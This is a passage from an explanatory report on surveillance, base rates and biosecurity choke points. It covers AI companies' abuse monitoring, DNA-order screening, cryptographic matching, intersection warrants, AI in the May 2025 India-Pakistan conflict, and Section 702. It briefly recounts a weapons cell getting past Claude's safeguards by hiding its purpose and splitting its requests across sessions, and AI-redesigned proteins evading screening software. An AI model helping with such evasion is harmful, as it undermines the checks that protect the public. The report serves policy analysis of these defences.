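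This could greatly reduce the work of a second check. Suppose a language model reviewed each file flagged by the version of Skynet that finds 50 of 100 couriers and wrongly flags 4,400 phones. If the model rejected 95 per cent of the innocent people and kept 90 per cent of the couriers, 45 couriers and 220 innocent people would remain, and precision would rise from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Human analysts could then examine the remaining 265 files carefully.

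As with the reviewers at Minab, a second check helps little if it uses the same data as the first. The model will probably do better if it also reads the content of calls or messages, but the agency will then intrude further into the lives of thousands of innocent people. More data does not always help, either. John Hollywood, a RAND Corporation analyst whom McKendrick quotes, found diminishing returns when police added data to models that predict crime.

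A better model also cannot make up for the missing confirmed cases. An agency would need roughly 100 of them to measure a detection rate to within 10 percentage points, and the NSA had seven. Engineers can generate thousands of artificial couriers, but these will behave as the engineers imagine couriers do. Real couriers may also change their habits once they learn what the software looks for, which the leaked slides revealed. The model might then miss new couriers while still recognising the old ones perfectly in tests.

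The shortage of examples is worst for catastrophic attacks. An agency could train a program on smaller attacks or on failed plots such as Aum Shinrikyo's, but it would have no way to test whether the program could recognise someone planning a catastrophic attack.

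## Monitoring AI services and DNA orders

Nearly all of Skynet's flags would have been wrong, because very few of the phones it searched belonged to couriers. Checks at a choke point can be much more precise. For example, someone who wanted to make a virus might have to buy synthetic DNA, and the companies that sell it could check each order. These checks would collect nothing about people who never order DNA, whereas Bostrom's universal surveillance would record everyone.

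Suppose 10 people in a country of 300 million are preparing a biological attack, and all of them have to order DNA from suppliers with 100,000 customers. A detector catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand.

| | Whole population | Customers of DNA suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 300 million | 100,000 |
| Attackers caught | 9 | 9 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 300,000 | About 100 |
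| Precision | 0.003% | 8% |

A choke point is useful only if attackers cannot avoid it. If half of the ten attackers could get what they needed elsewhere, checking orders would catch four or five of them, and precision would fall to about 4 per cent. The group of customers also has to be small. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, more than twice the population of the United States. A company looking for attackers among that many people faces much the same base rate as a government searching a whole country. But it has better evidence than the NSA had, because its users type out what they want to do.

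### How AI companies watch their users

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Monitoring is meant to catch the requests that get past this training, and it usually works as follows:

1. A classifier scores each conversation while the model is answering. In the system OpenAI described for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model then judges whether the answer would be dangerous.
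2. If the score is too high, the software blocks the answer.
3. After repeated or serious flags, staff review the account. They may read conversations and look for linked accounts.
4. The company can warn or ban the user, share its findings with other companies, or tell the authorities.

Anthropic added protections of this kind to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, though it had not shown this. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. A version from January 2026 refused about 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

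On a service with 100 million conversations a day, flagging 0.05 per cent means flagging 50,000, nearly all of them presumably from students, doctors, novelists and legitimate researchers. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 520 reviewers a day. A company can accept that many false alarms when it blocks answers, because a blocked answer does little harm, but not when it reports people to the police. Nobody knows what share of real attackers are detected, because there is no record of which ones were missed.

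Both companies publish some of what they find. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, mostly for hacking, scams and covert propaganda. Anthropic's 154-page report of 10 September 2026 covered a selection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Lo que ha destapado Anthropic*. Some of them involved suspected work on biological weapons. Anthropic said no company had publicly shared evidence of such misuse before, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*.

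Journalists described these biology cases differently. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) described attempts to develop biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) referred to "potentially dangerous biological research" by several scientists and state-backed groups. Outsiders cannot judge which description is more accurate, because the same experiment can help develop a weapon or a vaccine and they cannot read the conversations. Since the users included trained scientists, the cases are weak evidence that AI is enabling amateurs to make biological weapons.

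*Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (Raj, 2026) describes how a weapons cell in Yemen linked to the Houthi movement used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over several sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared intelligence with governments and companies, but the group already had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

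*Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes another user, linked to Iran, who had Claude help select American naval targets. According to OKDIARIO, the same account was also used to design parts of a state system for tracking people inside Iran by their number plates and phones. Anthropic found these plans by monitoring its users.

### Who decides, and what users learn

Company employees decide what to report, without needing a judge's approval. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police.

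OpenAI had already faced a case that fell short of this threshold. In June 2025 it banned an account whose user had described violent scenarios. According to the Wall Street Journal, staff debated whether to alert the police, and the company decided against it. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones.

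A looser threshold also means the police receive the names of more people who were only angry or writing fiction. OpenAI does not publish how often its staff review a flagged account and find it harmless, so nobody outside the company can say how many. The argument for reporting more is that the police can check records a company doesn't have, such as gun licences and earlier visits to a person's home. A report from an AI company is therefore most useful as a reason to look further, as McKendrick argued about flags in general.

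Users learn little about this monitoring, though both companies state in their policies that they scan conversations for abuse. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A banned user can appeal, but only to the company that imposed the ban. If a company gives a user's details to the authorities, it will not normally tell the user, since a warning could ruin an investigation. An innocent user who is not told has no chance to correct a mistake. Separate laws limit when a government can demand communications on its own initiative.

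### Models that nobody monitors

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file of numbers that makes it work. Anyone can download the file and run the model on their own computer, where no company can see the conversations or close the account. On 26 May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 models that generate text, according to CSIS. Most are probably small models or slightly altered copies of others, so the total is a poor measure of how many could help an attacker. But Byman and Subrahmanian think that the newest open-weight models are not far behind those of the large companies, and that independent developers have had little reason to add safeguards.

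An attacker who knows about monitoring can therefore use an open-weight model and accept somewhat worse help. Not everyone takes that precaution. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an explosive device. Monitoring may catch careless people, but it protects much less against the rare skilled attacker whom Bostrom and Sotos worried about.

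Developers can leave the most dangerous biological data out of an open-weight model's training, but they cannot recall the model after release if this precaution is not enough. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that Chinese developers release more of their models openly, so rules that rely on company safeguards would reach less of China's industry.

### How much AI helps a novice

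The best evidence on whether AI helps amateurs in a laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

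Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from AI lowering the completion rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 6, which would nearly double it. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make the work easy for beginners, but it does not show that they gave no help.

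AI looks much more capable in written tests. In a 2025 test of practical laboratory problems, virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent on the full test. Biologists often say that amateurs fail because laboratory work requires practical skill as well as knowledge. But SecureBio and RAND researchers who read the trial's transcripts found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The trial is therefore less reassuring about later models, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can give a beginner practical skill.

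Models have improved since the trial, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models appears to have been published. For now the public has to rely largely on what developers report about their own products. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The assessment of well-resourced groups does not contradict the trial, which tested novices, because such groups already have staff and equipment.

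According to another edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the outside organization SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and described its review as the first of its kind. SecureBio could do this only because Anthropic agreed to share the full text, and other companies can decline.

### How suppliers check a DNA order

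DNA suppliers have a great advantage over AI companies because they see the order whichever AI model the customer used to prepare it, including one running on the customer's own computer. A customer can order a strand of DNA or RNA, the two nucleic acids, by sending a supplier its sequence of chemical letters, called nucleotides. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key choke point because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly checked the order.

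A careful supplier now works in roughly this way:

1. It confirms who the customer is.
2. Software compares each stretch of the ordered sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If a stretch matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the reason for the order.
4. The supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it.

Harmless organisms share much of their DNA with dangerous relatives, so a simple search for similarities would produce many false alarms. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American framework of 2024 reduced this problem by excluding sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism or toxin, and by allowing suppliers to exempt sequences with no known risk. Most customers are legitimate researchers, some of whom need DNA from dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines.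 If their orders are wrongly flagged, they may face a delay and some questions, which is much less harmful than being wrongly flagged by Skynet or Lavender could be.

Gammack heads a DNA company that screens its orders. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that screening also costs suppliers money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a rival that skips it may win the sale. He wants the government to make screening compulsory for everyone. His company would benefit from such a rule, but his point about incentives is sound.

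He also warns that AI could weaken screening by redesigning dangerous sequences so that they no longer resemble known ones. In October 2025, researchers found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past suppliers' screening software. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the proteins would have been dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared. It is encouraging that defenders found the flaw first, but someone will have to keep looking for new ones and make sure that every supplier installs the updates.

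### American, British and European rules

For most of the past twenty years, screening DNA orders was voluntary everywhere. By late 2026, the United States had a policy with penalties, Britain had guidance, and the European Union had a proposal.

| | Status in November 2026 | Who has to screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November, fully in force in October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |
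| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody, but the guidance is for all suppliers and users | None |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All companies that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | Audits, and fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue |

Severance and Jordan describe the new American policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (Nuclear Threat Initiative). It replaces the 2024 framework, which President Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software by trying to get past it. Until now,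 suppliers have largely vouched for themselves. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised. Machines already in use remain a risk because manufacturers are only encouraged to replace them or buy them back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this problem in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. She also noted that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

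The largest gap is that the rules apply only to people who receive federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has none. A lone attacker would probably not have federal funding either. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to screen.

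Congress could close this gap. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make all gene-synthesis suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that falls on another industry, but that does not make the proposal wrong. By mid-November Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor a similar House bill.

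Under the British guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The EU proposal would cover private buyers as well as publicly funded ones, so it could be stricter than either. It is not yet law, and each member state would have to enforce it. *Closing the implementation gap* mentions free screening software from the non-profit organisation IBBIS, which could make compliance cheaper for small suppliers.

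China has no national screening rules, though ChinaTalk estimates that it has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers. Some large Chinese companies, including BGI, screen voluntarily as members of an industry consortium. An international standard published in 2024 sets out how to screen, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries do not have to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins hope that access to the American market will persuade foreign suppliers to comply with American rules, which they think could plausibly affect about half of the world's orders. That seems too optimistic for a policy limited to federally funded buyers, but more realistic for a law covering every American buyer.

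Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims by 2030 to have more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening orders and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would still have a 28 per cent chance of success. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could go to one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public information to leave attackers uncertain about which companies are lax. This would also make lax companies harder for honest customers to identify, and for regulators too unless they had confidential access to test results.

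Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the American policy but thinks the minimum length of 50 nucleotides leaves room for evasion, particularly if a buyer spreads orders among suppliers. Each supplier sees only its own orders. Sharing orders would help reveal suspicious combinations but would also expose customers' unpublished research and trade secrets to competitors.

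### SecureDNA's encrypted matching

Cryptography can make some checks possible without this exposure. Esvelt helped to found SecureDNA, a free screening service that handles pieces as short as 30 nucleotides. Carsten Baum and colleagues, who described it in 2024, had to protect two secrets. Customers do not want outsiders to read their sequences, and a public list of the most dangerous ones could guide an attacker. The service works in these steps:

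1. Software at the supplier cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one with a random number.
2. It sends the scrambled pieces to several independent computers. Each holds part of a secret key, applies its part and returns the result without learning what the piece was.
3. The supplier's software combines the results and removes its own random number. Each piece is now a code that nobody could have calculated alone.
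4. A database holds codes made with the same key from dangerous sequences. It compares the two sets of codes and reports any matches to the supplier.

The supplier still knows the whole order, because it has to make the DNA. The database operator learns roughly how long the order is and whether any pieces match. Customers must trust the people holding the parts of the key not to combine them. Governments must trust the supplier to submit the sequence it actually makes. Everyone must also trust whoever writes the list, since outsiders cannot read it to check for mistakes.

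Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs, or paired letters, of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The test showed that the system could handle real commercial orders, but not how many attackers it would catch, because presumably few or none of the customers were attackers.

### Clio's summaries

AI companies have a harder task than matching a sequence to a list, since the meaning of a conversation depends on its context. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, lets staff study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations:

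1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small.
4. Another model checks the descriptions for private information before staff see them.

In a test on artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category. Anthropic has used it to find coordinated abuse, such as networks of accounts producing spam, and to check what its classifiers miss or wrongly flag.

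The minimum group size protects privacy but makes Clio unsuitable for finding a lone attacker, whose conversations might be the only ones of their kind. Staff still see what groups of people talk about, and a few authorised employees can trace a group back to accounts for safety investigations. Users have to trust Anthropic, which stores the original conversations, writes the instructions for the models and sets the minimum group size. SecureDNA, by contrast, divides its key among several parties.

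### Intersection warrants

Police face a different problem when they know where a suspect has been but not who the suspect is. The FBI faced this with two bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits. It collected records of the phones near several of the banks and looked for numbers that appeared more than once. The FBI caught the men, but it also collected the numbers of 149,999 innocent people, according to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*.

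Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), proposed what they called an intersection warrant, which would reveal only the numbers that appear on every list. It would work as follows:

1. A judge approves the places and times, and a limit on how many numbers the search may reveal.
2. Each phone company encrypts its list of the phones that were nearby.
3. Several independent bodies, such as the police, a court and a watchdog, each add their own layer of encryption to every number and shuffle the lists.
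4. A number on two lists now has the same coded form on both, so the bodies can find matches without knowing whose numbers they are.
5. If the number of matches is within the limit, each body removes its layer from the matching numbers only.

A search for phones that were near several crime scenes may reveal innocent people too, despite the title of Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals*. Suppose a region has 5 million phones, and 1 per cent of them are near each of three bank robberies. If people moved about independently, an average of five phones would be near all three by chance (5,000,000 × 0.01³). A fourth robbery would cut this to 0.05. In practice there would be more matches, because a delivery driver, for example, may pass every bank on the same road. The search would also miss a robber who left his phone at home once.

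*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) extended the method to searches through a suspect's contacts, and its experiments suggested that this was practical. The bodies still learn how long the lists are and how many numbers match. The public must trust that at least one of the bodies will refuse an improper search, and that the phone companies, which already hold everyone's location records, will not hand them over outside the protocol.

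Yale Alumni Magazine's *This just in* quotes the researchers' claim that the right technology and policy would allow both strong national security and strong privacy. They have a good case that the FBI did not need to see 149,999 innocent people's numbers. But encryption does not limit what a government may search for. The police could use the same method just as effectively to identify people who had attended three opposition rallies.

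*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), an American law article, proposes two limits on searches that scan everyone but reveal only suspects. The government would have to run them even-handedly, and it could arrest someone only for conduct serious enough to justify prison. DNA screening could meet both conditions fairly easily if suppliers checked every customer, because preparing a biological attack clearly justifies prison. Under the American policy of November 2026, however, suppliers have to check only scientists with federal grants, so a private buyer may face no check.

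## The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 and strikes on armed groups across a border

A government can make its own DNA suppliers check orders and its own phone companies hand over records, but it has no such power over an armed group based abroad. It must either ask the host country's government for help or act alone, as India did in May 2025. Within four days India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were attacking each other's air bases. Fewer than 200 people died, far below the threshold for a catastrophe, but *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) describes the confrontation as the most severe between the two countries since their 1971 war.

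### Four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack and suspended a treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan denied involvement and said India had staged the attack.

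The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs what followed. Clary wrote it within three weeks of the ceasefire and expected later evidence to change parts of it.

- 7 May: Shortly after midnight, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. It avoided military targets. Pakistan said it shot down six Indian jets, and Clary found evidence for up to four.
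- Nights of 7 and 8 May: India reported waves of Pakistani drones and sent its own drones against Pakistani air defences. Pakistan denied launching any.
- Night of 9 May: Both countries fired missiles at military bases. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including Nur Khan, near the capital. It is unclear who fired first that night.
- 10 May: The two armies agreed a ceasefire by telephone.

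India said that the strikes of 7 May killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said that they killed 40 civilians. Clary doubts that many militants were there, because Pakistan expected an attack and had worked to empty likely targets. Accounts of the scale of the drone attacks also differ. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* says that Pakistan attacked 36 locations in India on 8 May, but Pakistan's military said that day that it had attacked none.

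President Trump announced the ceasefire and credited American mediation. India says that Pakistan asked for the ceasefire and that the two countries settled it between themselves. Both accounts are probably partly true. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told India that Pakistan was willing to stop, and the two armies then agreed on the terms.

### From a terrorist attack to strikes on air bases

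A crime by a few gunmen became a conflict between two armies in five steps:

1. Attribution. India blamed the Resistance Front and the larger group behind it.
2. Responsibility. India held Pakistan's government responsible for both.
3. Violation of territory. India struck inside Pakistan and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan called them an act of war.
4. Retaliation. Pakistan shot down Indian jets and, according to India, sent drones.
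5. Strikes on military sites. India attacked radars and then air bases, and Pakistan fired at Indian bases.

India thought the crisis began at Pahalgam, while Pakistan thought it began with India's strikes. Each government could therefore see its own actions as a defensive response.

India published little evidence of Pakistan's role before the strikes. According to the Stimson Center, most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. That record makes Pakistani involvement more likely but doesn't show who ordered a particular attack. In late July Indian forces killed three men and said tests matched their rifles to cartridges from Pahalgam. This was better evidence about the gunmen, but it came nearly three months after the strikes and revealed little about what Pakistan's government had known.

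The law on responsibility is also contested. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state is responsible for an armed group's operation only if the state had effective control of that operation. Some governments, including the United States, claim a right to strike a group if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Under that view, India would not need to prove that Pakistan ordered an attack. On 12 May the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, went further, saying India would no longer distinguish between terrorist masterminds and the governments that sponsor them. If India treats Pakistan's sponsorship as settled, it only has to identify the group behind an attack to justify striking the Pakistani state.

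McClafferty, who interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, concluded that both sides mostly escalated on purpose but also misread each other. Because Pakistan denied sending drones on the night of 7 May, the Pakistani public saw India's response the next morning as a new attack. India thought the response was proportionate, but it hit Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's largest cities, after drone attacks on much smaller Indian cities.

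The strike on Nur Khan was probably the most dangerous moment. The base is in the same military district as the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons, though more than a kilometre from it. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India was not aiming at nuclear facilities. One said the location was meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistani leaders could have taken the strike as a threat to kill them before they could order retaliation, which would have put their second-strike capability in doubt. A few hours later Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that a meeting had been scheduled.

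### What officials have said about AI

Nothing in the public record shows that AI caused the escalation, but India's army says it used AI heavily. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the conflict, said in October 2025 that AI had shortened the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he added that a human stayed in the loop.

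The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the system combined live data with 26 years of older records, and that Sahni put its accuracy above 94 per cent. The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor* reports that the system predicted where a Pakistani "gun or missile unit" would be on the border. The AI that Sahni described was therefore used to find the Pakistani army, not terrorists. India's Press Information Bureau says "multi-agency intelligence" confirmed the nine militant sites, and there is no public confirmation that AI helped find them.

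Nobody outside the army appears to have checked the 94 per cent figure, which could be the system's precision or its detection rate. If the system found 94 of 100 weapons but also named 200 empty positions, its detection rate would be 94 per cent and its precision 32 per cent (94 / 294).

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. The claim is plausible, since India reportedly used Israeli Harpy drones and Pakistan recovered matching debris. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source without an operator's approval. But it dates from the 1990s and only follows a signal, so its use is weak evidence about modern AI.

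People also used AI to make false information about the war. McClafferty describes fabricated recordings of Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat. Nobody has shown that a fake changed a military decision in this conflict, but a convincing fake of a leader ordering an attack could be far more dangerous.

### How better monitoring could cut both ways

Better monitoring would help most by finding the gunmen before they attacked, so that no crisis began. After an attack, it could keep a government from blaming the wrong group. It could also show which building the group used and when bystanders were away, so that the government could hit fewer places and kill fewer people.

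Monitoring is less helpful for judging the host government's role. SIPRI notes that AI is much better at piecing data together than at inferring intentions. Suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure which group carried out an attack, 80 per cent sure that it uses the building they want to hit, and 60 per cent sure that the host government supported the attack. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is 46 per cent (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6). If AI made the analysts 99 per cent sure about both the group and the building, the chance would rise only to 59 per cent, because the doubt about the government would remain. A minister who is told the analysts are 99 per cent sure might mistakenly apply that figure to the whole case.

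Faster attribution could also lead to earlier demands for action. India waited 15 days before it struck, which gave other governments time to urge restraint. If the government had used software to attribute the attack to a group within hours and had announced the result, the public might not have accepted such a long wait. McClafferty's interviewees warned of "commitment traps", in which leaders who have made threats in public feel forced to carry them out.

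More precise strikes may also tempt governments to strike more often. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded from the conflict that clearly defined objectives leave room for punitive strikes, and it called for persistent surveillance. Suppose better intelligence halves the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war, but a government now strikes after three in four attacks instead of one in four. It would strike three times as often at half the risk per strike, so the total risk would rise by 50 per cent.

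Some of the best evidence would also be impossible to share without revealing how it was collected. If India released an intercepted call, the group would learn which phone India was monitoring. AI makes it harder to provide convincing evidence because a model may flag someone based on many weak signals, as Skynet did. An intercepted order to attack might persuade a sceptical government, but a high score from a rival's secret software would not.

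### The American campaign against drug cartels

The United States also went from targeting armed groups to attacking the state it blamed for them. In February 2025 it designated eight criminal groups as terrorist organisations, including Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. From September it attacked boats that it said were carrying drugs, and had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. American officials accused Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, of leading a cartel. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas and captured him, reportedly with some help from Anthropic's Claude.

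American intelligence agencies had concluded in April 2025 that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with Tren de Aragua. This weakened one of the main arguments for treating the gang as an arm of the state, though it did not settle the separate drug charges against Maduro. The campaign went ahead anyway, so better intelligence will not necessarily restrain a government that has other reasons to act. Venezuela had no nuclear weapons and little ability to retaliate, so each step of the campaign was far less risky for the United States than the strikes on Pakistan were for India.

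### Ways to slow the escalation

Sharing evidence would give the host state a chance to arrest suspects before any missile strike. Four days after Pahalgam, Pakistan offered to join a neutral investigation, and India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty that they distrusted such offers because of the aftermath of the 2008 Mumbai attack, when India says that it gave Pakistan evidence against Lashkar-e-Taiba and that Pakistan took no meaningful action. A host state that protects a group could also use the evidence to warn it. India could reduce this risk by sharing only evidence that doesn't reveal its sources, such as ballistics tests, but that might not be enough for an arrest.

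Independent investigators would be more credible than either government. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in March 2010 and killed 46 sailors, South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. After 55 days, they blamed a North Korean torpedo, and South Korea restricted trade with North Korea instead of attacking. The investigation gave South Korea time before it responded, but North Korea still denied responsibility and China did not endorse the finding. India would object that 55 days is too long to wait if the group may attack again, and it has resisted outside involvement in Kashmir for decades. If the case depended on AI, the investigators would need to see the data behind the model's output, which intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to show them.

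Hotlines are faster. India says it told Pakistan over the military hotline on 7 May that its strikes were limited to terrorist sites, but Pakistan still retaliated. On the morning of 10 May, the Pakistani officer in charge of operations rang his Indian counterpart, who did not take the call because, India says, he was in a meeting. They spoke four hours later and agreed the ceasefire that afternoon. The hotline helped only once both governments wanted to stop fighting, and each side suspects that the other may use it to deceive.

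India and Pakistan could also agree on more places that neither will attack. A 1988 agreement already forbids strikes on each other's nuclear installations, and both appear to have respected it in May 2025. It does not cover air bases such as Nur Khan, where a conventional strike could look like an attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces. Wilfred Wan of SIPRI, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, suggests that rivals tell each other which actions they would see as escalatory. A longer list of protected sites would help India and Pakistan do this. But it might also reveal where Pakistan keeps its nuclear forces, and Pakistan could shelter ordinary fighter jets at a protected base. The two governments would have to start talking first, and in the BBC's *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds*, the former Pakistani diplomat Husain Haqqani said that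 neither side saw any need to reach out to the other.

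## Section 702 and the legal limits on large-scale surveillance

An intercepted message can show who planned an attack and who helped. The United States collects messages on a very large scale under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. The section expired in June 2026, but the surveillance continues. Congress is arguing mainly about what agencies may do with Americans' messages that they collect incidentally. AI makes that question harder because many legal limits apply only when an analyst runs a search.

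### How the surveillance works

Normally, an agency that wants to intercept someone's communications in the United States for intelligence purposes must show a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the person is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removes that step for foreigners abroad:

1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification. It sets out what kinds of information the agencies want and the rules for choosing targets and searching the results. The court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs.
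2. The court reviews the rules but not the individual targets.
3. Analysts choose the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the country, and list their phone numbers and email addresses.
4. American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of those accounts.
5. Analysts search the collected messages, sometimes by an American's name, number or address.

When a Section 702 target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect both sides of the conversation. The government calls this incidental collection and has not published an estimate of how many Americans it affects.

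The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence, estimated in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before. Only 606 people were targets under the parts of FISA that require individual court orders. If the court had to approve every Section 702 target separately, it would face about 960 cases a day, which is the main practical argument for approving the whole programme at once.

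ODNI stresses that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, because analysts select each target. Skynet, by contrast, used records from 55 million phones. Even so, the messages to and from 350,000 Section 702 targets make a very large database.

### Evidence of its value

The best-known success of Section 702 came in 2009, when the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan and intercepted an urgent question about making explosives. The FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, reported that in about 30 of the cases it reviewed, surveillance under Section 702 had first revealed a terrorist or a plot.

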